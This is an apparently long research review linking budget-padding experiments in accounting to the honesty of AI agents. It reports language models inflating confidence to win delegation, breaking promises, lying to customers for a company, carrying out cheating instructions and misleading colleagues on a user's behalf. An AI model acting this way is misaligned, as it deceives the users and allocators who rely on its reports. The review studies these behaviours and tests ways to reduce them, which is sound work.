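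How often the agent should bluff depends on how much trust it has to lose. If the user's trust would survive a failure, a self-interested agent should bluff on every hard task. If a single failure would end her trust, the agent has to compare the two fees. Let *w* be the weight it puts on the first round's fee, and 1 − *w* the weight on the second. A bluff wins the first fee but has an 85% chance of failing and losing the second, which a truthful low report would have kept safe. The agent does better to bluff every time if:

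*w* > 0.85 × (1 − *w*), or *w* > 0.46

A more patient agent should bluff only some of the time. If it never bluffed, the user would forgive its failures, so it could start bluffing without penalty. A single failure would end the user's trust if it always bluffed. The agent therefore settles on a rate of bluffing at which a failure leaves the user undecided about whether to trust it again.

Self-interest alone can produce partial lying, so an allocator who finds that an agent exaggerates on half of its hard tasks can't conclude that something like a conscience restrained it on the other half.

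### What the model did

Arghal and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. They put it in 100 situations, combining 25 sets of user beliefs with four values of *w*, and gave it an easy task and a hard task 20 times in each. The model claimed high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones. It almost never understated its chances, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that understate their ability so that they can avoid a visible failure.

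The table gives the share of hard tasks on which the model claimed high confidence, with the theoretical prediction for a self-interested agent.

| User's trust at the start | | *w* = 0.05 | *w* = 0.25 | *w* = 0.45 | *w* = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would survive a failure | Theory | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Would end after a failure | Theory (average) | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
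| | Model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| Too low for her to delegate | Theory | none | none | none | none |
| | Model | 38% | 50% | 46% | 53% |

At *w* = 0.65, theory predicts that the agent will always bluff if the user trusts it at all. The model bluffed 72% of the time.

The close match in the fourth row is misleading. The predicted bluffing rates average 57%, but they range from 14% to 93% depending on the user's beliefs. The model bluffed on 52% to 62% of its hard tasks almost regardless of those beliefs, so its average matched the predicted one by coincidence.

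### The same incentive on real questions

On the mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chance of being right, the game doubled the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.096 to 0.192.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Extra confidence when right rather than wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
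| Accuracy when confidence was 0.90 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Higher confidence accounts for only about a third of the increase in the gap between confidence and accuracy. The rest came from the model getting more questions wrong, and the researchers could not find out why. Accuracy still fell when they shortened the game prompt, raised the limit on answer length or removed the instruction to reason. So it would be wrong to treat the whole increase as exaggeration for gain. The confidence reports did become less useful, though. More than half of those in the game were exactly 1.0, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones only half as well as before.

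The exaggeration is clearer on questions where the model's plain confidence was low. When it was below 0.6, the model reported 0.6 or more in the game 65% of the time. Some of this may be chance, because a model's answers vary from run to run and an unusually low figure will tend to be higher on a second attempt. Asking the plain question twice would show how much of the increase is due to chance.

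The tone of the prompt may have contributed too. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that cues about attitude in a prompt consistently raised the stated confidence of three small models. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) reports that praising competence made confident wrong answers more frequent in gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from the same family as the one in the game. A useful control would keep the game's language but pay the agent the same fee whether or not the user delegates, so that any remaining extra confidence would come from the wording.

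### What the exaggeration costs the user

Suppose a user has 100 tasks, half easy and half hard, and her agent claims high confidence on all the easy ones and 28 of the hard ones, which is the 56% rate in the experiment. With an honest agent, she would delegate only the easy tasks and gain 12.5 in total compared with doing everything herself. If she believes the exaggerating agent, she also delegates the 28 hard tasks and loses 12.6 on them, which leaves her slightly worse off than if she had no agent.

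A more sceptical user can avoid the loss by refusing to delegate. But she still can't get the 12.5, because she can no longer tell from the reports which tasks are easy.

Arghal and colleagues calculate that, over the full two-round game, a user who takes reports at face value loses 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent. If she knew how the agent reported, she could recover 20% of the original gain. The remaining loss, about 48% of the original gain and 71% of the total loss, is unrecoverable because the reports no longer contain the information she would need. The unrecoverable share of the loss rises from 59% when the user thinks a tenth of agents are honest to 95% when she thinks nine tenths are. In the second case, she probably does best to keep believing high reports, even though she knows that some are false.

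About two thirds of the loss falls in the second round, which the experiment did not measure. The calculation assumes that strategic agents always bluff in that round, as theory predicts, but the model bluffed less often than theory predicted in the first round. The 68% figure is therefore probably too high for this model under this prompt.

Greater ability reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. If every agent is strategic, a user who believes their reports gains nothing from having them unless at least 64% of the agents are able. Even if all are able, she loses 36% of the possible gain. When several agents compete for the same slot, as in the systems Zhou and colleagues study, an inflated report also pushes out another agent.

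### Caution or a lying cost

The model bluffed 72% of the time, although bluffing every time was the best strategy. Arghal and colleagues think it was too pessimistic about the user. If a person had done the same, an experimenter would probably have attributed the shortfall to a reluctance to lie.

The evidence comes from the model's own estimates. The prompt asked it to state, for each possible report, the payoff it expected in this round and the next. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model's figures implied a 68% chance that she would. When nothing could damage its reputation, the model expected to earn only 44% of the second fee, even though that fee was guaranteed. These errors make bluffing look less profitable than it is. When the model's figures gave one report a higher total payoff than the other, it chose that report 95% of the time.

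The researchers also used these figures to predict how often the model would bluff in each situation. These predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with its actual behaviour, compared with 0.02 for predictions based on the correct payoffs.

This is good evidence that caution played a part, but it doesn't rule out an aversion to lying. The model wrote its expectations and its report in the same response, so a model that tends to avoid false reports might have written down low payoffs for bluffing and then acted on them. The 95% figure also excludes almost a third of responses, in which the two reports had exactly the same expected payoff. Even a slight aversion to lying should show in these ties, because the model expected to lose nothing by reporting honestly.

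Results from a different version of the prompt suggest the opposite. The researchers asked the model how likely the user was to delegate after each report, then calculated how much payoff the model gave up by not choosing the better report. Mistaken beliefs about the user explained 39% of this shortfall. The other 61% arose because the model didn't act on its stated beliefs. Reluctance to lie could cause that, but so could careless reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the form of the question changed the model's behaviour.

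The form of the question certainly mattered. The researchers ran five versions over the same 100 situations:

| What the prompt added or asked for | High confidence claimed on hard tasks |
|---|---|
| The payoffs, and a note that a strategic agent's report need not be true | 86% |
| Also a description of the user as rational and short-sighted | 83% |
| Also the model's estimate of how likely she is to delegate | 71% |
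| Instead of that estimate, an explanation of how the report affects the next round | 62% |
| Also the expected payoffs for each report, with no limit on length | 56% |

The model bluffed least when the prompt drew its attention to the next round, which is consistent with it protecting its reputation. But that prompt also gave it more room to reason, and reasoning may affect honesty directly. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) tested models on realistic moral dilemmas that varied in how much would be lost by being honest. Reasoning consistently made the models more honest, whereas earlier studies had found that people tend to be less honest when they have time to deliberate. The content of the reasoning didn't fully explain the effect.

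A simple lying cost also doesn't easily explain how the model responded to the size of the gain. Where the user's trust would survive a failure, only the first fee was at stake in a bluff. Raising *w* from 0.05 to 0.45 made that fee count nine times as much, but the model's bluffing rate rose only from 55% to 58%. A reporter weighing the gain against a fixed discomfort should have reacted more. However, Evans and colleagues found that human managers didn't lie more when lying paid more, and nobody takes this as proof that managers have no lying cost.

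A larger problem is that the prompt told the model to play an agent willing to lie. It told the model, "You are STRATEGIC and HIGH-ABILITY", explained that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, and instructed the model to maximise its payoff. Experimenters also explain the payoffs to human managers, but they don't assign them a character. The 56% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model would lie without such instructions, and the model's restraint may only reflect how it plays the role. In a smaller test, the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often when the researchers told it that it was a low-ability agent, even though this doesn't change what it can earn from either report on a given task.

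### When models favour the truth

In an accounting study, *On humans and AI*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues (2026) found a stronger preference for truth in language models than in people. They asked both to play a chief financial officer whose company has been publishing biased reports. Investors know about the bias and correct for it. The officer must decide whether to stop biasing the reports, even though stopping may mislead investors for a time.

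Suppose the company has always overstated its profit by 10 and investors have learned to subtract 10. If the true profit is 90, a report of 100 leads them to the right figure. If the officer starts reporting the truth, investors will see 90 and conclude that the profit was 80, so the true report will mislead them, at least until they notice the change.

Models were more inclined than people to choose truthful reporting and gave less weight to competing ethical considerations. They also responded more consistently to ethical guidance from the institution, while people became more indecisive under pressure from management. The models' moral judgements agreed more closely with the policies they recommended than people's did.

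This looks like a preference for true statements in themselves, which is what a lying cost describes, since the biased report did not fool anyone. But somebody who recommends honesty to an imaginary company gives up nothing, whereas a manager in a budget experiment earns less with every truthful report. The judgement shows which answer a model endorses, but finding out whether the model would still give that answer when another one pays better requires an experiment that rewards misreporting.

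People's judgements about lying can also differ from their conduct because the stakes affect what they count as a lie. In experiments by Abdel-Rahim, Hales and Stevens, managers did not think it dishonest to label their own pay as production cost, though investors did. Training that rewards reports for winning approval or work could create a similar gap between a model's judgements and its conduct.

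Models do break their word in some games. In the experiments behind *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a model announced an action, learned how many other agents had announced the same one, and then chose what to do. It was prompted to maximise its outcome, and leading models readily broke their public promises out of self-interest. This differs slightly from padding a budget, because a padded cost report is false from the start, while a promise can be sincere when made.

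*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studies a situation closer to a resource request. Agents submitted rankings of the partners they preferred, and a fixed procedure paired them up. Agents that misreported their preferences often got a better partner under one procedure that people can exploit, but often ended up worse off under a more complicated one. The models seem to have been willing to misreport under both procedures but good at it only under the simpler one.

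The preference for truth that Bertomeu and colleagues found can't be used to predict what models will do when they compete for something. The settings differ in too many ways to say how much of the contrast comes from the payoff. For example, in the games, models were told to pursue their own advantage, while the financial officer had duties to other people. A direct comparison would give the same model the same reporting decision twice, once asking what somebody ought to do and once rewarding the false answer.

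### The truth plus a constant

A much larger experiment gave models a payoff and a private fact but did not settle whether they were honest. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, as biased advisers. The adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who then picks a number. The receiver wants to match the true number, but the adviser wants the receiver to pick a slightly higher one. For example, with a bias of 0.12 and a true number of 0.40, the adviser wants the receiver to pick 0.52.

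In the standard economic theory of such games, the adviser can't credibly send a precise number, because the receiver would expect the number to be too high. The adviser can only send vague messages. With a bias of 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has just two, "below 0.26" and "above 0.26".

The models generally sent the true number plus their bias, so with a bias of 0.12, a true 0.40 became 0.52. Anyone who had seen enough of these messages could subtract 0.12 and recover the true number exactly. The researchers therefore describe the models as revealing up to 4.5 times as much information as the theory predicts.

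A message can reveal information without being true. A receiver who took the model's message of 0.52 literally would choose the action that maximised the model's payoff, so the message shows none of the restraint that keeps a manager from claiming all the available slack. The reports remained biased when prompts stressed honesty, with almost no difference from prompts that told the model to maximise its payoff.

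But the models may not have regarded the message as false. Most of their messages were bare numbers, and "0.52" could be either a lie ("the number is 0.52") or an honest request ("please choose 0.52"). Rankin, Schwartz and Young raised the same difficulty about early budget studies.

The experiment also doesn't show what the models would do if being vague reduced their losses, because vagueness would have increased them against a receiver who had learned the models' habits. The adviser's loss is the square of the distance between what it wanted and what the receiver chose, so with a bias of 0.12, an adviser whose message reveals the true number loses 0.0144 on average. With the vague two-message strategy, it would have lost about 0.050, more than three times as much. When the researchers told models how many intervals the theory called for, GPT-5.5 stated a correct interval in 65 to 80% of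 its messages, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 84 to 99%. The older models without built-in reasoning never did. Stronger models evidently could produce the strategic message when prompted towards it, but didn't use it when it would have increased their losses.

### Training and the baseline

Training a model to avoid false statements might also unintentionally train it to sound too sure. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) cites earlier findings that tuning on human feedback can worsen the overconfidence models express, and that tuned models are often more overconfident than they were before tuning. Its own experiments traced much of the stated overconfidence to a small group of components inside the models. These components raised confidence whether or not the answer was correct, and adjusting the ten most important greatly improved calibration.

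Such a bias would raise an agent's reported confidence before anyone offered it a fee. It would also be hard to call either a lie or a sincere belief, since the paper suggests a mismatch between the parts of the model that track facts and the parts that put confidence into words. A model that strongly tends to avoid deliberate lies could still send an allocator inflated numbers.

Honesty tests such as the MASK benchmark use a model's neutral answer as the measure of its belief, so they would miss this inflation. An allocator who wants accurate figures therefore also needs to check them against outcomes.

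### A wording test for models

The most direct way to test whether models hold back from lying would be to run the factual-assertion comparison on them. This comparison needs no neutral answer as a baseline, because its two versions offer the same reward and differ only in wording.

Suppose a prompt states that a project will bring in 200 and cost 120, that the funder can't see the cost, and that the funder will automatically pay any request up to 200. In half of the runs, the model must complete the sentence "This project costs ...", and in the other half, "I propose that the funder receives ...". Automatic funding removes the risk of refusal, and with only one round, the model has no reputation to protect.

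The possible motives then lead to different results:

| What guides the model | Slack claimed when stating the cost | Slack claimed when proposing a split |
|---|---|---|
| The payoff alone | 80 | 80 |
| Caution about refusal or reputation | 80 | 80 |
| A preference for equal shares | 40 | 40 |
| A lying cost with *k* = 0.025 | 40 | 80 |

If Arghal and colleagues are right about their model, it should claim everything in both versions once the prompt makes clear that it won't be penalized. If it claims less only when it has to state the cost, something about making a false statement is holding it back. For practical purposes, the lying cost would be the payoff it gives up to avoid making that statement, whether or not it feels any dissatisfaction.

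The Confidence Game could have a similar variant. Instead of reporting an 85% or 15% chance of success, the agent would choose between "give me this task" and "keep this task". The user would respond to each choice as she now responds to a high or low report. An agent that asks for hard tasks more often than it claims high confidence in them would be showing an aversion to making that claim. The prompt should also tell the agent exactly when the user delegates, so that it can't underestimate her willingness to do so.

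Models react to small changes in a prompt, which makes this comparison riskier than it is with people. For example, the word "propose" might make a model behave like a negotiator even if it had no aversion to lying. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* deals with a similar problem. It runs each task several times and includes a placebo condition, because any added sentence might change an agent's behaviour whatever its content. A wording test would need the same precautions and several phrasings of each version.

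The researchers would also have to decide what goal to give the model. With no goal, it may report the true cost because it has no reason to do otherwise, but if it is told to maximise its payoff, it may take that as permission to lie. The researchers could instead give it an ordinary goal that extra funds would serve, such as completing more repairs for a client, and use the same goal in both versions. The amount of slack would still depend on the goal chosen, but the difference between the versions would be easier to interpret.

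## Sharing the gain, copying peers and competing

The experiments so far mostly involved one manager and one superior. Real managers also have staff who would benefit from a generous budget, colleagues writing their own budgets, and rivals for the same money. These people can change what a manager reports even when the manager's own gain from padding stays the same.

### When an assistant shares the slack

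In Church and colleagues' first lira experiment, 87 managers each made six reports, each time with a new assistant who had no say in the budget. About half of the managers kept all the slack they created, and the rest split it equally with the assistant.

Splitting the slack would normally halve the manager's gain from padding. To prevent this, the researchers adjusted the exchange rate. A dollar cost 120 lira when the manager kept all the slack and 60 lira when the assistant took half, so 100 lira of slack earned the manager 83 cents in both cases.

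| | Manager keeps the slack | Assistant gets half |
|---|---|---|
| Average slack (lira) | 975 | 1,093 |
| Honesty score | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Managers who thought the assistant wanted padding | 3 of 43 | 43 of 44 |

Sharing the gain roughly halved an honesty score that was already low. The evidence for this is modest, because the reported p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a value above 0.08.

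About half of the assistants also saw the actual cost and the manager's report. The researchers expected this to restrain managers who kept all the slack, because the assistant could see how selfish they were, but it made no difference. Managers said they cared little about the assistant's impression of them, rating its importance at about 4 on an 11-point scale.

Church and colleagues explain the effect of sharing with the psychologist Bandura's theory of moral disengagement. People usually avoid conduct they consider wrong because they would condemn themselves for it, but they can escape this self-criticism by seeing the conduct in a better light. A manager whose assistant also gains from a lie can think of it as looking after the team, and so feels less guilty than if the same lie benefited only the manager.

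### Excuse or kindness

The managers may have been acting on something other than an excuse, such as a dislike of unequal pay. When the manager keeps the slack, every extra lira widens the pay gap within the pair, whereas equal sharing leaves it unchanged. To test this, Church and colleagues recruited 23 more pairs and let the managers choose whether to keep 50% or 80% of the slack. A dislike of unequal pay should have led them to choose 50%, but they chose 80% in 106 of 136 reports. Their honesty score was 0.11, about the same as when managers had to share equally.

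Plain kindness is harder to rule out. In the earlier model of lying costs, suppose the manager values each dollar that goes to the assistant at a fraction *a* of a dollar of their own. Under equal sharing, the assistant gains as much as the manager, so the manager's satisfaction becomes:

satisfaction = *s* + *a* × *s* − (*k*/2) × *s*²

The best amount of slack rises from 1/*k* to (1 + *a*)/*k*. Average slack in the experiment rose by 12%, which requires an *a* of only 0.12, or somewhat more if many managers were already requesting the maximum. But a manager with an *a* below 1 would still choose to keep 80%, because giving the assistant a dollar costs the manager a dollar. The extra condition is evidence against a concern for equal pay, but its result is consistent with either an excuse or mild kindness.

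In the second experiment, 45 assistants first stated how far they thought the budget should be inflated. In a later session, 45 managers each sent one report for a project that cost 4,743 lira, and shared any slack equally with their assistant. Some managers saw their assistant's answer and were told they could ignore it.

| What the manager knew about the assistant's wishes | Managers | Average slack (lira) | Honesty score |
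|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant wanted a truthful budget | 16 | 473 | 0.62 |
| The assistant favoured padding | 14 | 970 | 0.23 |
| Nothing | 15 | 939 | 0.25 |

The assistant would have earned the same from each lira of slack in all three groups, so managers who only wanted to enrich the assistant had no reason to create less slack in one group than in another. The pattern is better explained by managers using the assistant's gain as an excuse to lie, which is hard to do when the assistant has asked for the truth. Managers may also have wanted to please the assistant, or may have taken its answer as a sign of what other people consider right.

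Managers who didn't know their assistants' preferences behaved like those whose assistants favoured padding. They seem to have assumed that their assistants approved of padding, although 17 of the 45 assistants had chosen the most honest answer on the scale. Church and colleagues link this to elastic justification, the idea that people favour their own interests in a decision as far as its ambiguity allows.

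### Pounds, dollars and tokens

A lie may also be easier to excuse when it doesn't lead directly to cash. In *The effects of measurement basis and slack benefits on honesty*, Church, Kuang and Liu (2019) had 81 students request steel for a factory under a trust contract. Some made the request in dollars and others in pounds, but each pound cost one dollar, so the numbers were identical. Students received 10% of the slack, either in cash or in tokens that they exchanged for cash in another room.

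| Honesty score | Paid in cash | Paid in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Request in pounds of steel | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Request in dollars | 0.07 | 0.12 |

Students were noticeably more honest only when they made the request in pounds and received cash. The researchers argue that writing a dollar figure makes people think about their own financial interest, while the extra step with tokens makes the lie feel less like taking money. In line with this, students who reported in dollars and received cash said they found slack more desirable, which partly explained their lower honesty.

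The two effects did not add up, perhaps because honesty was already close to zero and had little room to fall. The test for this also depends on a one-sided p-value of 0.043, so the effect of dollars under cash payment is the safer finding. Requests for computing power often resemble the combination of pounds and tokens, because a team leader who asks for extra processor hours names no sum of money and benefits only later, when the project goes well.

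### Closeness to the superior

Firms often try to bring managers closer to their superiors, which can either reduce budget padding or encourage it. In *The Behavioral Effects of Social Distance and Residual Claim Distribution*, Kuang, Majerczyk and Yang (2023) added an owner above the superior, and the owner and superior shared what was left after the manager's padding. Before the budget task, some managers teamed up with the superior in a contest, while others competed alone against the superior and owner.

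Managers who had teamed up with the superior padded their budgets less when the superior and owner split the surplus equally, but more when the superior received only 5%. When the superior received a third, teaming up had no significant effect.

Kuang and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. Managers care more about the income of a superior they feel close to, but they also worry less about that superior's disapproval. If the superior has little to lose, only the second effect matters much. As with the silent assistants, managers may assume that someone friendly with them would approve.

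### What colleagues report

Colleagues can influence a manager's report even if they gain nothing from it. In *How does Peer Honesty Affect Focal Manager Honesty*, Paz, Reichert and Woods (2014) showed some managers every report in their group and others only the least honest ones. Both groups reported less honestly than managers who saw no reports, and came to see dishonest reporting as more acceptable.

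Seeing a selection of the worst reports would naturally give managers a bad impression of their colleagues. More surprisingly, the full set did so too, even though it included any honest reports. Managers may have paid most attention to the examples that suited them, or they may have initially overestimated their colleagues' honesty. If they overestimated it, even an accurate picture of the group's behaviour would make the group less honest.

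The effect of comparison also depends on what people compare. In the ranking experiment mentioned earlier (Sooy, Brown and colleagues 2014, *The Effect of Rankings on Honesty in Budget Reporting*), rankings did not affect managers' pay. Compared with random rankings, ranking managers by the profit they left to the firm made them more honest, and ranking them by their own earnings made them less honest. Padding moves money from the firm to the manager, so moving up one ranking tends to mean moving down the other. Managers who saw both rankings were about as honest as those who saw only the ranking by firm profit.

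Colleagues may restrain padding if they can punish it. Plähn (2024), in *The Influence of Peers on Managerial Honesty in Participative Budgeting*, found that the threat of peer sanctions can increase honesty by enforcing a shared expectation of truthful reporting. A pooled profit-sharing plan can strengthen this effect. In the experiment with assistants, by contrast, sharing the slack reduced honesty. The results probably differ because assistants who receive part of the slack benefit from padding, while colleagues who share the firm's profit have a reason to object to it.

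### Rivalry for limited funds

When a superior can't fund every project, the effect of rivalry depends on what wins the money. Take the earlier setting, where any cost from 0 to 200 is equally likely, and suppose that *n* managers compete and the superior funds only the lowest request. A manager who pads more earns more if the request succeeds, but is less likely to succeed. If every manager cares only about money, auction theory gives the best request as:

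request = cost + (200 − cost) ÷ *n*

The slack share is therefore 1/*n*. It is 1, the full amount, without a rival, 0.5 with one rival and 0.25 with three. A manager whose project costs 120 and who faces one rival requests 160. An aversion to lying or a preference for equal shares led to the same request in the earlier examples, so honesty scores from a contest of this kind are weak evidence of honesty.

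Rivalry has the opposite effect when managers compete on the earnings they forecast for a project. If the superior funds the highest forecast and nobody penalises the winner for falling short, exaggerating improves a manager's chances. An honest manager then risks losing the whole project, whereas under a trust contract they would give up only the slack.

Brüggen and Luft (2011) studied this general kind of rivalry in *Capital rationing, competition, and misrepresentation in budget forecasts*. Church, Kuang and Liu cite their work as support for the idea that each further step of lying bothers the liar more than the one before. If so, managers who try to outbid one another will stop exaggerating at different points, and the money will tend to go to whoever minds lying least. The funded forecasts could then be much less honest than the average forecast. The same danger arises when AI agents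 compete under top-K selection.

### Asking on somebody else's behalf

An AI agent usually requests resources for a user or a team, so other people nearly always share the gain. Delegating the request also gives the user a new way to avoid lying in person. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a version of the die-roll task in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten rolls on a screen and earned between one and six cents for each, depending on the number reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to do it.

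| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| They chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| They set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

The results came from 597 people. A repeat in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate gave very similar figures. Someone who writes a rule such as "if the roll is 2, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who sets the dial can ask for more profit and leave the program to work out how to get it.

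The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so someone who moved it one setting away counted as a partial cheat. This classification may exaggerate the contrast, but the main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers directly.

Köbis and colleagues then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for people and those for models.

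The agents' behavior differed much more than the instructions they received. The researchers paid 975 people to act as agents, with a bonus for following orders. When told to cheat as much as possible, only about 40% of them fully complied. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time.

In a further experiment, people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. A 35% tax on it went to the Red Cross. Some of them instructed their agents to declare nothing:

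| Agent | Declared all income | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Language models | 35% | 4% | 61% |

People and models were equally likely to declare everything despite the instruction. But many of the people who cheated still declared part of the income, like the partial liars in the Zurich experiment, while the models mostly either refused or carried out the whole instruction. The models' behavior isn't what one would expect from a reporter whose discomfort grows with the size of the lie.

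### Which prohibitions worked

The researchers tried three messages to stop the models from cheating. The first was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, the second stated that inaccurate reports of the die roll were dishonest, and the third was an explicit ban: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". Each message appeared either in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's request.

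The explicit ban at the end of the user's request worked best in both tasks. In the die-roll task, it was the only message that stopped the three newer models from cheating in most cases, although GPT-4 responded well to every message. In the tax task, any message at the end of the user's request led to mostly honest declarations, except from Llama 3.3.

This is awkward for an allocator because the most effective ban names the exact lie, so someone has to anticipate it. The ban also has to follow the user's own words, and the user may want the false report.

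Those models are now old, and newer ones vary widely. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests 18 models as customer-service agents. Each model first had to show that it knew what the customer was entitled to, such as a refund. One version of the prompt gave the agent a business reason to deny the claim but did not mention lying. The other told it to deny the claim and invent an explanation. The table shows how often the agent made a false statement to a customer who began with medium trust.

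| Model | Business reason only | Instruction to lie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 86% |

Across all 18 models and all levels of trust, the average rose from about 24% without an instruction to lie to about 69% with one. The prompt that told models to lie also assigned them a deceptive role and gave worked examples, so the increase isn't due to the instruction alone. But some models evidently lie for the company without being told to, and others refuse even when told.

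### Honest agents with padded figures

An agent that never lies can still submit a padded request if the user lies to it. Suppose a user needs 100 hours of computing time, and a safeguard limits the agent to requesting 80% of the user's stated need. If the agent takes the user's word, a truthful user gets 80 hours, while one who claims to need 125 gets 100.

*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) proves a general version of this point. Telling an agent the truth is the user's best policy exactly when no lie would steer the agent to an action that is better for the user. When Dube imposed a cap of this kind on models from five providers, honest users of every model missed out on gains that they could have recovered by inflating what they told the agent. Restricting the agent can therefore move the lie from the agent to the user, and an allocator who examines only the agent won't find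 it.

### Groups of models

Other agents can also change a model's behaviour. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), five agents each received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each token contributed returned only 0.32 tokens to its contributor. The agents could announce their plans beforehand, so the researchers could compare promises with contributions.

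Qwen Plus contributed nothing in a group of its own copies that could not communicate. In mixed groups with an elected supervisor who could fine or reward the others, it contributed in every round and gave about 19 of its 20 tokens on average. Without a supervisor, agents in mixed groups that included Qwen contributed 9 to 19.5 percentage points less often. But when four Claude agents were grouped with one Qwen agent, the group contributed 99.5% of the time, even without a supervisor.

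This only looks like the reverse of the experiment by Paz and colleagues, in which learning about peers made managers worse. Pressure from a group can improve what an agent does without making its statements reliable. When Qwen played with its own copies, adding a supervisor raised the share of decisions in which it contributed from zero to between 56% and 76%, but between 13% and 33% of its promises were still false.

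Supervisors came up for election every five rounds, and agents could privately offer each other deals for votes. When the job paid no salary, only Claude and Qwen offered deals. When it paid five tokens per round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok did too, but GPT-4o still offered none. The agents kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace.

GPT-4o, Claude and Grok broke no promises when everyone could see the supervisor's punishments, but broke 2% to 4% of them when the punisher's identity was hidden. With five runs per condition and no estimate of how much the results varied, differences this small could be due to chance. Each agent was also prompted to maximise its own earnings, so the game doesn't show how agents would report on behalf of a team.

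### Can helping others excuse a model?

For a manager, the assistant's gain is an excuse if it makes the manager more willing to tell the same lie for the same money. Telling a model that a lie would help the user may have a different effect. The agent's task is usually to serve the user, so the user's gain takes the place of the manager's own payoff. The model may also treat the user's wishes as an implied order. Neither explanation assumes that the model is reluctant to lie and needs an excuse.

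*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) provides the best evidence for something closer to an excuse. In its simulated company, agents negotiate over tasks for four employees. Two employees, Alice and Carol, have privately told colleagues that they want to avoid working with Bob, who has harassed them. One of them must share a task with him, so their agents compete for the other task. The agents have instructions to keep private matters private, but another agent keeps asking for their reasons.

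Of 140 agents built on seven open-weight models, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob, and 107 of these misled the others, although nobody had told them to lie. Forty-one made false claims, for example that Alice was well prepared for the other task. The remaining 66 presented a true but secondary consideration as their real reason.

The agents' written reasoning often resembles moral disengagement. Of the 41 agents that made false claims, 20 first noted that the claim was false. Eighteen of those then argued the doubt away, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true. An agent only following an order would not need to persuade itself that its statement wasn't a lie.

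But the reasoning may not have caused the lies. Taraz and colleagues added the instruction "never lie on Alice's behalf" to a version of the prompt with strict confidentiality rules. The number of agents making false claims stayed at about 30 in 100, but the number that did so without noting the falsehood rose from 9 to 16. If agents had to reason away their doubts before lying, those that raised no doubts should have lied less. The increase is small and could be chance, but it suggests that agents may not need an excuse to lie, even when they give one.

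The instructions also affected how many agents deceived. When the prompt did not mention confidentiality, 38% of agents avoided deception altogether, compared with 20% when it told them to protect private information. The agents also had an unusually sympathetic reason to keep the secret, and an agent trying to protect a victim of harassment may behave differently from one trying to get a larger computing budget.

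On this evidence, the user's benefit probably works mainly as a goal or an implied instruction. To show that it also works as an excuse, experimenters would need a beneficiary that the agent has no duty to help. In a version of the assistant experiment run with AI models, an unrelated team could receive a share equal to the slack the agent claimed for its own user. If this made the agent pad more, the experimenters could then let it help the team honestly, at a small loss to its user. An agent that cared about the team should accept at least some of these offers, so one that padded more but never accepted any would be using the team as an excuse.

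The two prohibitions on lying also differed in how much they left open to interpretation. An agent can obey "never lie" by deciding that its claim isn't a lie, as managers did when they relabelled their own pay. A ban on misreporting a die roll leaves much less room for this. The equivalent rule for a budget request would forbid the agent to include a safety margin in its best estimate and require it to state any margin as a separate figure.

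## Monitoring, reminders and cost targets

A superior who suspects managers of padding their budgets can keep the pay formula and try something cheaper, such as learning more about costs, asking managers to explain their figures, reminding them to be honest or naming the cost the firm hopes to see. A manager who cared only about money would ignore all of these, because lying would still pay as much as before. Random audits with fines differ because they lower the expected gain from lying.

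### Narrowing the range of possible costs

In this research, an information system is any source that gives the superior a rough idea of what a project should cost, such as records of similar jobs. Hannan, Rankin and Towry (2006), in *The Effect of Information Systems on Honesty in Managerial Reporting*, compared no system with a coarse one, which gave the superior a wide range of likely costs, and a precise one, which gave a narrow range. The manager's pay did not depend on the range. But managers handed their budgets to the superior in person, so anyone who asked for far more than the range suggested had to face someone who could see that they had.

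Managers were more honest with a system than without one, but less honest when the system was precise than when it was coarse. Hannan and colleagues explain this as managers trading off money against looking honest.

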